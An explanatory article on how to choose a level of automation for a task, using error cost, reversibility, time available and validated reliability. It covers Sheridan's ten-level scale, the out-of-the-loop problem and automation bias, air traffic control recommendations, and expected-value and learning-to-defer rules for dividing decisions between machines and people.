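# Choosing a level of automation from reliability, error cost and reversibility

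## Levels of automation and the four criteria

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person used to do. Few machines take over a whole job at once. An autopilot, for example, holds a course that the pilot chose, and a bank's software may refuse a loan itself or pass the file to a clerk with a recommendation. Engineers use *level of automation* to mean how much of a decision or action the machine carries out without a person, from fully manual to fully automatic. Choosing the level also determines who holds *decision authority*, the power to make a choice take effect.

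Psychologists were already debating how much of air traffic control to automate in 1951, and two engineers proposed a numbered scale of automation levels in 1978. Proposals since then have repeatedly used four criteria: how serious an error would be, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to act, and how well tests have established the machine's reliability.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners is a good example. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a mid-air collision, announces a manoeuvre to the pilots, such as "climb, climb, climb". The pilots then have five seconds to begin it (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself. It occasionally issues an unnecessary advisory, and pilots may disregard one when they are sure it is wrong.

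The right level of automation depends on the time available and the stakes, even when the machine's accuracy stays the same. If a collision-warning system gives five minutes' warning, there is little reason for it to fly the manoeuvre itself, because the crew can look at the traffic display and call the controller. If it gives half a second, advice is useless because the pilots can't respond in time. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) cites a flight experiment on this kind of delay. The experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average just to start moving the controls. The stakes are low when a machine chooses the cabin temperature, so no pilot would want it to ask first.

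### The ten-level scale

The numbered scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which examined how an operator and a computer could divide control of a remotely controlled undersea vehicle's arms and sensors. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a short version that Sheridan published in 1992. The table below paraphrases the short version and adds the human role at each level in the right-hand column.

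| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Deciding whether to follow it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
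| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Monitoring or review |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person only on request | Monitoring or review, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting | Review of whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4.

The difference between level 5 and level 6 is important because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5 (*approval*), the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees, so an operator who is busy or asleep blocks it. At level 6 (*veto*), the machine acts after a set time unless a person stops it, so the same operator lets the action through. The designer's choice between the two therefore determines whether an inattentive operator will err by blocking a correct action or by allowing a wrong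 one. The veto period also has to be long enough for someone to understand the case. If it is shorter, the system effectively operates at level 7.

From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, so they do not distinguish *monitoring* from *review*. In monitoring, the machine acts at once while a person watches and can intervene. In review, a person checks the decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. An operator with a hand near the stop button and an auditor reading last month's log could both be working with a level 7 system, but only the operator can prevent anything. At this end of the scale, a designer therefore has to state when the person looks and what they can still change, as well as the level number.

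A broader criticism is that the scale has only one dimension, so any increase in automation appears as a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers should seek high levels of both. Power steering, for example, supplies most of the force while the driver keeps full control over where the car goes. The objection is fair for the design of tools, but it is weaker when the question is whether an action goes ahead if nobody responds, because the designer must then choose between levels 5 and 6.

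The single number also leaves out differences within one system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. TCAS gathers and analyses information by itself, suggests a decision, and leaves the flying to the pilots. The paper also proposes criteria for choosing a level.

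### The four criteria

*Error cost* is the harm that a wrong decision does. It needs two entries because a system can be wrong in two ways. In a *miss*, the system fails to act or warn when it should. In a *false alarm*, it acts or warns when nothing is wrong. If a smoke detector misses a fire, someone may die, whereas a false alarm interrupts dinner.

A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows why misses and false alarms should be counted separately. The crew of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but they did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier and which adds drag. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by retracting the brake when the pilots applied full thrust, and finds it hard to imagine why anyone would want full thrust with the brake extended. Here a miss, leaving the brake out,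 destroyed the aircraft, while a false alarm, retracting it unnecessarily, would have done almost no harm. That is a strong case for automating this one action, even if the crew keeps authority over the rest.

Even where misses are terrible, the designer should limit false alarms, because too many of them lead to misses. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard for human factors warns that people ignore, distrust or switch off a system that often gives false alarms. The problem is worse when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds in one healthy hour out of a hundred. In those 10,000 hours it will sound about 101 times, and only one of those alarms will be for a real fault.

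*Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the effects of an error after noticing it, and how much time, money and effort that takes. A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan a week later, but the applicant may have lost the house by then. Reversibility also depends heavily on how soon someone notices the error. If a company keeps deleted files in a backup for thirty days, an owner who notices within that time that a file is missing can recover it, but after that the deletion is permanent.

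Automation can make people slower to notice a failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) describes how automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller might open the inlet valve a little further each hour to hold the level steady. The gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, after which the controller can't compensate any further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor the variables they control for unusual movement. Requiring the operator to keep a log is a weaker remedy because, as she notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same physical action is therefore less reversible at level 8 or 9 than at level 7, since fewer people will learn of it in time.

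The *time window* is the time between when a decision is needed and when it is too late to act. For a TCAS advisory, it lasts seconds. Whether the window is long enough for a person depends on what they have to do in it. Starting a practised movement takes a second or two. Working out what has gone wrong in a plant takes longer, and Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown only where the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator does this. Building a full picture of a plant takes longer still. Operators who run one by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

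Her advice follows from these times. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Where a failure can develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures in between, heavily practised drills can give the operator some time.

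This conflicts with other FAA guidance that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Applied literally to Bainbridge's reactor, that guidance would leave a suggestion on the screen while the core overheats. The FAA recognises the problem in a neighbouring rule that people should be able to override automation unless they have too little time to decide. The two positions are compatible if high risk raises the standard of proof a machine must meet before it may act alone, while a very short response time rules out a human decision. The remaining choice is then between an automatic response and not running the process at all.

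That standard of proof is the fourth criterion. *Validated reliability* is an error rate measured by testing under conditions like those of use, with its uncertainty stated. A system that made no errors in 100 independent trials could still have a true error rate close to 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would complete 100 trials without an error about one time in twenty. The result also holds only for cases like those in the trials. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use, can make a good test result nearly irrelevant. For example, passing every trial in daylight is little evidence that a camera system will work in fog. The FAA therefore requires tests in a realistic operational setting, with representative users, and with the automation failing as well as working.

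### What supervision does to the supervisor

A designer who is unsure of a machine will usually add a person to watch it. This helps only if the person can do the job, and research has found that people who only supervise automation can lose awareness, vigilance and skill, which makes them slow or wrong when they must take over. This is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. As early as 1951, Fitts and his co-authors noted that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose some skill at landing by hand.

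Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She adds that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process oscillating and then be unable to tell whether the plant or their own correction is at fault. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is out of practice and has more to do. One response is to stop short of full automation so that people stay involved. Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored this idea in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* by comparing various divisions of control between operator and computer.

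Approval keeps the person involved in every case, but it is vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a nurse might give the dose on the screen although the patient's chart contradicts it, which is an error of commission. The FAA distinguishes this from an error of omission, in which the automation fails to flag a problem and the person overlooks it too. According to the FAA, early training may reduce errors of commission among new users, but it is less likely to reduce errors of omission or the errors of experts.

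Careful checking also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. She also raises a harder problem. If the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human has no clear basis for rejecting its answer. She thinks the person can at most judge whether the decision looks acceptable at some higher level. An approval step may therefore be much less useful than its place on the scale suggests.

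### Why comparing abilities is not enough

The oldest method for dividing work between people and machines is to ask which is better at it. In their 1951 report, Fitts and his co-authors, ten psychologists planning research for the US air traffic system, drew up two lists, which designers still call the Fitts list. They concluded that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. The psychologists added that they could not foresee what machines people would later build, and several entries on the human side are now out of date.

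The method would have problems even with an up-to-date list. Inagaki reports the standard criticisms that the list is too general, contains no numbers, and, to be usable, would need data that depend on the context and mostly do not exist. The comparison also changes during a shift, since an operator who outperforms the machine in the morning may be tired or rushed by the afternoon. Bainbridge adds that assigning each task to the better performer ignores how the division affects the person. Automation tends to take over the easy parts of a job, and the remaining parts become harder without them.

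A more basic gap would remain even with better data. A test showing that a machine makes fewer errors than its operator does not account for how serious the machine's errors are, how long they go unnoticed, or whether the operator would have had time to correct them. A machine that makes half as many errors is a poor candidate for sole authority if its errors are irreversible, but a good one if a clerk can correct each error the next morning.

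Even the 1951 report did not assign authority by ability alone. It recommended dividing decisions between pilots and ground controllers by giving each decision to the person best informed about it, close to where the information arises. Because people are poor monitors, it also recommended reversing the usual arrangement so that machines monitor people and make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Bainbridge gives a further reason for keeping people in some systems, regardless of who performs better: the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

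## The 2000 proposal and air traffic control

In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues turned criteria like these into a design procedure. The designer first has to ask how a given level of automation would affect the people who work with it, and then considers the machine's reliability and the cost of its errors. Automation changes people's work even when it takes over one of their tasks, and it can give them new things to coordinate.

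### The design procedure

In outline, the designer:

1. picks a function and identifies its type (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying it out);
2. proposes a level of automation for it;
3. estimates what that level would do to the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, manual skill and willingness to keep checking the machine (the *primary criteria*), and changes the level if the answer is bad;
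4. tests the surviving level against the *secondary criteria*, chiefly the automation's reliability and the cost of a wrong decision or action;
5. repeats the exercise until the level passes both sets of tests.

The procedure sets an upper bound on the level of automation, and designers may choose a lower level. If level 6 passes for some function, level 4 may still be the better choice because it costs less to build or because operators work better with it.

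The designer has to repeat the evaluation because the two sets of criteria affect each other. Wickens and Parasuraman, two of the proposal's three authors, had recently edited *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report by an expert panel that studied automation at the FAA's request. The panel cites experiments in which people with several tasks to do were worse at noticing failures in a consistently reliable automatic system than when they did the same job by hand. Making software more reliable can therefore make its operator worse at catching failures, so a designer who improves the software has to estimate the effect on the operator again.

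### Which decisions a machine may make alone

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. Their advice depends on this risk and on the time available.

High automation is a good choice when the risk is low, because it matters little if the operator loses track of what the machine is doing. Requiring people to approve every trivial action also leaves them less attention for the important ones.

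High automation also makes sense for a high-risk decision if a person could not respond in time, as with Bainbridge's reactor, an engine failure late in a takeoff run, or a fighter jet about to hit the ground.

The difficult decisions are the risky ones that a person has time to make, such as changing a patient's anaesthetic. Parasuraman and colleagues would let a machine make these decisions, even at level 10, but only if the designer never expects a human to take over when it fails. If someone may have to step in, the designer must show that the automation will not weaken the awareness, vigilance and skill that person would need.

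This condition counts against a very common arrangement, in which a machine runs everything and a person sits beside it as a backup. It also implies that removing the person altogether may be acceptable where keeping them as a backup is not, because a backup who can't do the job adds little safety and may lead the designer to accept a less reliable machine. The rule doesn't specify how reliable a machine must be before a designer may do without a human, and neither do the secondary criteria.

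The division into functions also allows a simple safeguard. When a machine selects a risky decision, the designer can leave a person to carry it out, which gives that person a "last chance" to notice a mistake before it takes effect. The National Research Council had recommended this for air traffic controllers, reasoning that having to speak an instruction or enter it by hand encourages them to review it.

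### Why a reliability of .997 may mean little

Parasuraman and colleagues are sceptical of single reliability figures such as .997, partly because these figures are statistically uncertain. If the figure came from three failures in 1,000 independent trials, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 0.6 to 8.7 per thousand.

More trials would narrow the range, but they would not help when a machine works as designed in a situation its designer did not foresee. The National Research Council describes an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in June 1994. Its software had calculated a smooth way to level off from the conditions at that moment. The crew then simulated an engine failure, and the software carried on as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and went out of control. The panel also mentions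 a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a backhoe. It doubts that any analyst would have thought of this in advance, let alone put a reliable probability on it.

Software and people are both hard to include in the calculation. An engineer who has tested a physical device at two nearby settings can usually assume that it will work at the settings in between. This doesn't hold for software, because one wrong character can completely change how a program behaves. Human error rates vary with fatigue, stress and experience, and one person's errors are not independent of another's. A junior controller may notice a senior colleague's mistake and hesitate to mention it. Multiplying their error rates would then overstate the safety of having two controllers.

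The panel still thinks the analysis is worth doing. Analysts can vary the assumed human error rate and see when the overall result changes. This shows where a human mistake matters most, even if they never learn the true rate.

### The recommended levels for air traffic control

An air traffic controller is responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart in a block of airspace called a sector. In its first report, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the panel wrote that there was no easy or single answer to which level of automation is right. It thought most people would want an alarm clock at level 7 or higher, and a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. Air traffic control is harder to place because it consists of many different functions.

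The second report, in 1998, therefore used separate scales for handling information, selecting a decision and carrying it out. According to the National Research Council, the report's central premise is that public safety requires a controller who can intervene when the automation fails, and even take over by hand. The 2000 paper puts the burden of proof on the designer under this same condition, which is consistent with the panel's limit on automated decisions. The table gives the panel's recommendations.

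| Function | Recommended automation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and combining information | High, if reliable | Predicting where two flight paths will cross |
| Selecting a decision with little uncertainty or risk | High | Handing an aircraft over to the next controller |
| Selecting a decision with more uncertainty or risk | No higher than level 4, one suggested option | Telling an aircraft to change course |
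| Carrying out a decision that the computer has suggested | Manual | The controller speaks the instruction to the pilot |

The two kinds of decision differ partly in predictability. The consequences of a handover are easy to foresee, but an instruction to an aircraft may go wrong because, as the National Research Council points out, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. Even a good decision can therefore belong in the riskier category.

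The panel applied this to tools that were then on trial or in development. One was the *conflict probe*, which warns controllers, perhaps twenty minutes ahead, that aircraft are on course to come too close. The National Research Council approved of it as a tool with high automation of information and low automation of response. It also illustrates Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can coexist, since the computer does nearly all the calculation and the controller still decides what to do. The panel was stricter about *data link*, which sends instructions to the cockpit as text. It recommended that an instruction affecting the control of the aircraft should load into the flight computer only if the pilot chooses to load it.

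The panel would consider exceeding its level 4 limit for risky decisions if the design prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and allowed recovery from failure. The recommendations chapter applies these conditions only above level 4, but the summary also applies them at level 4. By the summary's wording, even a tool that only suggests one option has to meet them.

Even a tool that only gives advice can make air traffic control less safe. According to the National Research Council, safety depends on the margin between the time controllers have after a failure before aircraft come too close and the time they need to recover. Automation can shrink this margin in two ways. Airlines and regulators introduce it partly to fit in more traffic, and closer spacing leaves controllers less time. Controllers who rely on the tool also lose practice, so they need longer to recover.

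Whether the system appears safe then depends on which recovery time the planner uses. Suppose the spacing leaves 40 seconds, the median controller needs 25 and the slowest needs 60. A planner who uses the median will call the system safe, even though the slowest controller needs 20 seconds more than the spacing leaves. The panel warned policy makers about this choice, but it had no measured curves for the time available or the time needed, and it described the relationship between automation and recovery time as plausible but hypothetical.

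The 2000 paper used air traffic control as its worked example and reached much the same levels. Because the two sources share authors, their agreement is weak support for either. The better test is whether people who work at higher levels of automation cope worse when it fails.

### Evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem

In an early experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make decisions at five levels of automation, from manual to fully automatic, and then removed the automation. The group that had worked with full automation did worst afterwards, according to a review by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

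Individual experiments since then have disagreed, so in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either a higher level of automation or the automation of a later function, such as selecting an action as well as analysing the situation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the resulting pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because higher trees fall harder.

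The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 if every increase went with a lower score, and 0 if the scores had no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
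| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better routine work and worse recovery. The benefit was more consistent than the harm, and the workload result was only borderline statistically significant. These numbers measure how consistently the effects pointed in one direction, not how large they were, so a designer can't use a correlation of −0.34 to predict whether operators will take two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

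The most useful finding is that the trade-off becomes severe when automation goes from analysing the situation to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation across this range, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure should be treated with caution because it rests on at most four experiments, since at least two of the six never measured performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people remember the state of a system better when they have had to choose actions in it themselves.

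If that boundary is real, the National Research Council's limit may be too high, because a level 4 tool recommends an action and so falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The findings also undermine the rule that a medium level of automation is best, since there was no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

Automation can also give wrong advice without breaking down, and this has been studied in professionals as well as students. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), airline pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and their performance fell further with the aid that recommended an action. Pilots followed its recommendations even when the feel of the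 aircraft contradicted them.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated the two problems more clearly. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and repair its faults. Some worked without help. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the right actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. Students had difficulty returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, but they showed automation bias with all three. Carrying out repairs themselves therefore protected the students' skill without making them check the diagnosis.

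This casts doubt on the "last chance" step. Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on the same task in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not viewed all the information they needed to check it, although they could open it with a click. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, which suggests that letting operators experience errors before they rely on the machine would help.

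Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found a result that goes against the general trend. Participants whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it recovered better after a complete failure than those whose aid only recommended actions. They had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. This doesn't establish that a veto makes people more careful than approval does, because the veto came with a fixed period for checking, and the extra time may explain the difference. Practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

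How people use the attention that automation frees also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' awareness fell below that of manual drivers when they took up other tasks. Handing the job back to people now and then may help. The National Research Council reports a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated engine display, did the task by hand for ten minutes, and then returned it to the machine. They then detected engine faults about 66 per cent better than before the manual period, and the gain lasted about twenty minutes. Designers can't do this with every task at once, or the workload that automation was supposed to remove would come back.

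### Do levels of automation help designers?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators, think this research has little to offer the designers of complex systems. In their 2018 commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that the participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. In those four, the correlation with routine performance was −0.82 in one, zero in two and +1 in the last. The three that measured awareness found no effect on it. A designer of a power station would be unwise to rely on a trend that comes mostly from students with a few hours' training.

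The criticism is fair, but the table behind it omits the harm that wrong recommendations did to professional pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment. The experiment is one of the four, and it appears only as a benefit to routine performance because the meta-analysis counted failure performance only when people had to go back to working by hand.

Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a fixed hierarchy. They dropped the hierarchy because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence,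 but mainly against giving a whole cockpit a single level, which the 2000 paper had already replaced with a separate level for each function.

A deeper objection is that thinking in levels focuses attention on a single question, how much the machine should do. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they also faced the questions of whether operators should deal with many automatic systems separately or through one system that links them all, and whether one crew member should handle that communication or everyone should hear it. They found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels.

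David Kaber, an engineer who had worked with Endsley on levels of automation, argues in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) that detailed design frameworks need descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that the experiments conflict and that the existing models predict poorly. He would refine the levels rather than abandon them, partly because researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative does not justify trusting a model that predicts poorly, and they doubt that finer levels would predict better. Wickens, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), is more optimistic and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

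The critics then tested the trade-off themselves in a full-scale nuclear simulator, using expert operators and realistic tasks (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). The crews followed plant procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and their measured awareness improved.

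Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in the experiment was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve stuck open in the simulator while the computer support kept working correctly. Good support should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. This objection seems right, since it is hard to see how the experiment can refute the effect if the automation never failed. In their 2018 commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves listed what appears to be the same experiment under *routine* performance.

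Each of the other objections is weaker on its own. In the awareness test, operators had to say which plant measurements were important, and someone could answer that correctly without knowing whether a given valve was open. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings less weight than measured performance.

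Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 meta-analysis included few real operators, and they consider it an open question whether its results apply to complex workplaces. Some papers cite it less carefully, such as Johnson (2025), which presents the trade-offs as clear findings of prior research.

For a designer, the dispute mostly affects step 3 of the 2000 procedure, estimating how a level of automation will affect its operators. The experiments give good reason to expect trouble once a machine starts choosing actions, but they can't show how much trouble a trained crew will have with a particular system. To find that out, the designer needs the kind of realistic test the FAA requires, with unannounced automation failures.

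## The expected-value test for a failure alarm

A test like that gives the designer error rates for the operators and for the machine. Under the 2000 procedure, designers were to consider such rates together with the cost of errors, but it included no arithmetic for doing so. Sheridan and Parasuraman, two of its three authors, addressed this in a separate paper the same year. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used expected values, the averages of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, to decide whether a person or a machine should do a failure-detection task.

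Suppose someone or something has to check a pump. The pump is failing with probability p, and a correct alarm that comes too late to act on counts as a miss. Correct decisions can be expensive too, since shutting down a failing pump stops production. That expense is the same whoever does the checking, so it drops out if the cost of a miss means the *extra* cost compared with catching the failure, and the cost of a false alarm means the extra cost compared with leaving a healthy pump alone. For person and machine alike, then:

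expected loss = p × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

The task goes to whichever option has the lower expected loss. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the pump is failing at one check in 100, and a missed failure counts as a loss of 1,000.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a failure | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a false alarm on a healthy pump | 5% | 10% |
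| Expected loss per check if a false alarm costs 10 | 1.495 | 1.19 |
| Expected loss per check if a false alarm costs 20 | 1.99 | 2.18 |

The machine is the better choice when a false alarm costs 10, and the person is better when it costs 20, even though neither's accuracy has changed. The machine saves 0.8 per check by missing fewer failures, but it raises 0.0495 more false alarms per check. The extra false alarms cancel the saving when each one costs 0.8 / 0.0495, or about 16. A designer who doesn't know the exact cost of a false alarm may still know whether it is above or below 16, which is enough to choose between the machine and the person.

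The answer is just as sensitive to how often failures happen. With false alarms at 20, the machine becomes the better choice once the pump fails at more than about 1.2 per cent of checks, which ageing alone could cause. Careful trials of the person and the machine are therefore of limited use if the failure rate is a guess.

The comparison should also use the machine at its best setting. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms. If the machine can estimate the probability of a failure, it should sound whenever that probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. That threshold is about 1 per cent when a false alarm costs 10 and 2 per cent when it costs 20. A machine set for a cost of 10 may therefore do worse in a comparison at 20 than it would if its threshold were reset.

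Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare modes of automation. In approval mode, the machine proposes a shutdown and a person has to agree. If the two err independently, this arrangement misses 11.8 per cent of failures, because either can block a correct alarm, but it stops a healthy pump only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the loss from a false alarm is 20, the expected loss is 1.28, much lower than for either alone. If it is 10, the expected loss is 1.23, slightly higher than for the machine alone. These figures leave out the person's time.

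Sometimes an operator's judgment doesn't change which action has the lower expected cost. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who gets an alert that a milk container is empty and can either start the cleaning process or go and look. When the operator also thinks the container is empty, an unnecessary inspection has an expected cost of about 750 shekels, compared with less than one for trusting the alert. The best policy is to trust the alert even when the operator suspects it is wrong. The operator still has formal authority over the decision, but the paper's measure of their responsibility for the outcome is zero.

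### Referring doubtful cases

A machine can decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. The standard rule goes back to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

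Chow's rule ignores how well the expert would handle a referred case. A blurred X-ray may be as hard for the radiologist as for the machine, in which case referring it only adds expense. Since 2018, research on *learning to defer* has addressed this by training the machine on the expert's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it learns where the expert does better. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting version of Chow's rule, which is that the machine should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert.

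If every error costs the same, the rule takes one step to derive. Deciding automatically costs the machine's error probability times the cost of an error. Referring costs the expert's error probability times the cost of an error, plus the expert's time and the delay. So the machine should refer a case when

machine's error probability − expert's error probability > (cost of the expert's time + cost of the delay) / cost of an error

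If an error costs 1,000, the expert's time 15 and the delay 5, the right-hand side is 2 per cent. A machine with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong should then refer the case to an expert with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but not to one with a 4 per cent chance.

When misses and false alarms have different costs, the range of failure probabilities at which a machine should refer a case to an expert is not centred on 50 per cent. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 20, and referring a case to an infallible expert costs 5 in time and delay. Ignoring a case has an expected cost above 5 when the probability of failure is above 0.5 per cent, and acting on it has an expected cost above 5 when that probability is below 75 per cent. The machine should therefore refer cases between 0.5 and 75 per cent. If it referred only those near 50 per cent, it would dismiss many cases that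 an expert ought to see.

When several experts are available, the machine can compare them in the same way. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests giving each expert a cost equal to a penalty for being wrong plus a fixed fee. The right choice could then be a nurse for one case and a specialist for another.

The rule needs good estimates of both error probabilities, which are hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An overconfident machine will keep cases it should refer to an expert, and its mistakes may go unnoticed because no expert sees those cases. Distribution shift makes this more likely.

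The expert's error rate also changes, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. In tests with simulated experts, it beat standard learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. In real use, the system can track an expert's accuracy only from the cases it refers, and only if someone later establishes the right answer.

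### Errors that someone can undo

The formulas so far treat every error as final. A simple way to include reversibility is to replace the cost of an error with an effective cost:

effective cost = full cost − chance of noticing the error in time × harm that can then be undone

The last term should be net of the repair cost. In the pump example, suppose a false alarm costs 20 because the pump stops for several hours, and an operator who notices within the first hour can restart it and save 10. If operators notice half the time, the effective cost is 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 15. That is below the crossover of 16, so the task goes back to the machine.

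Missed failures need their own calculation because people usually find them harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm stops the pump and someone complains, whereas a missed failure looks like normal running until the damage is done. The chance of noticing an error also depends on the level of automation. If the machine stops reporting its actions and operators then notice only one false alarm in ten, the effective cost rises to 19 and the person is again the better choice.

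Reversibility also makes referral to an expert harder to justify. If an error has a full cost of 1,000, but people notice half of such errors and can then undo 800 of the harm, its effective cost is 600. If the expert's time and the delay cost 20, the expert must be more accurate than the machine by 3.3 percentage points to justify a referral, compared with 2 points if the harm could not be undone.

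### When experts fall behind

The referral rule assumes a fixed price for the expert's time. That is reasonable if a company can hire as many reviewers as it likes by the case. But a hospital department or a fraud unit has a fixed team, so every case sent to it can make later cases wait. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this problem together with a machine whose reliability drifts.

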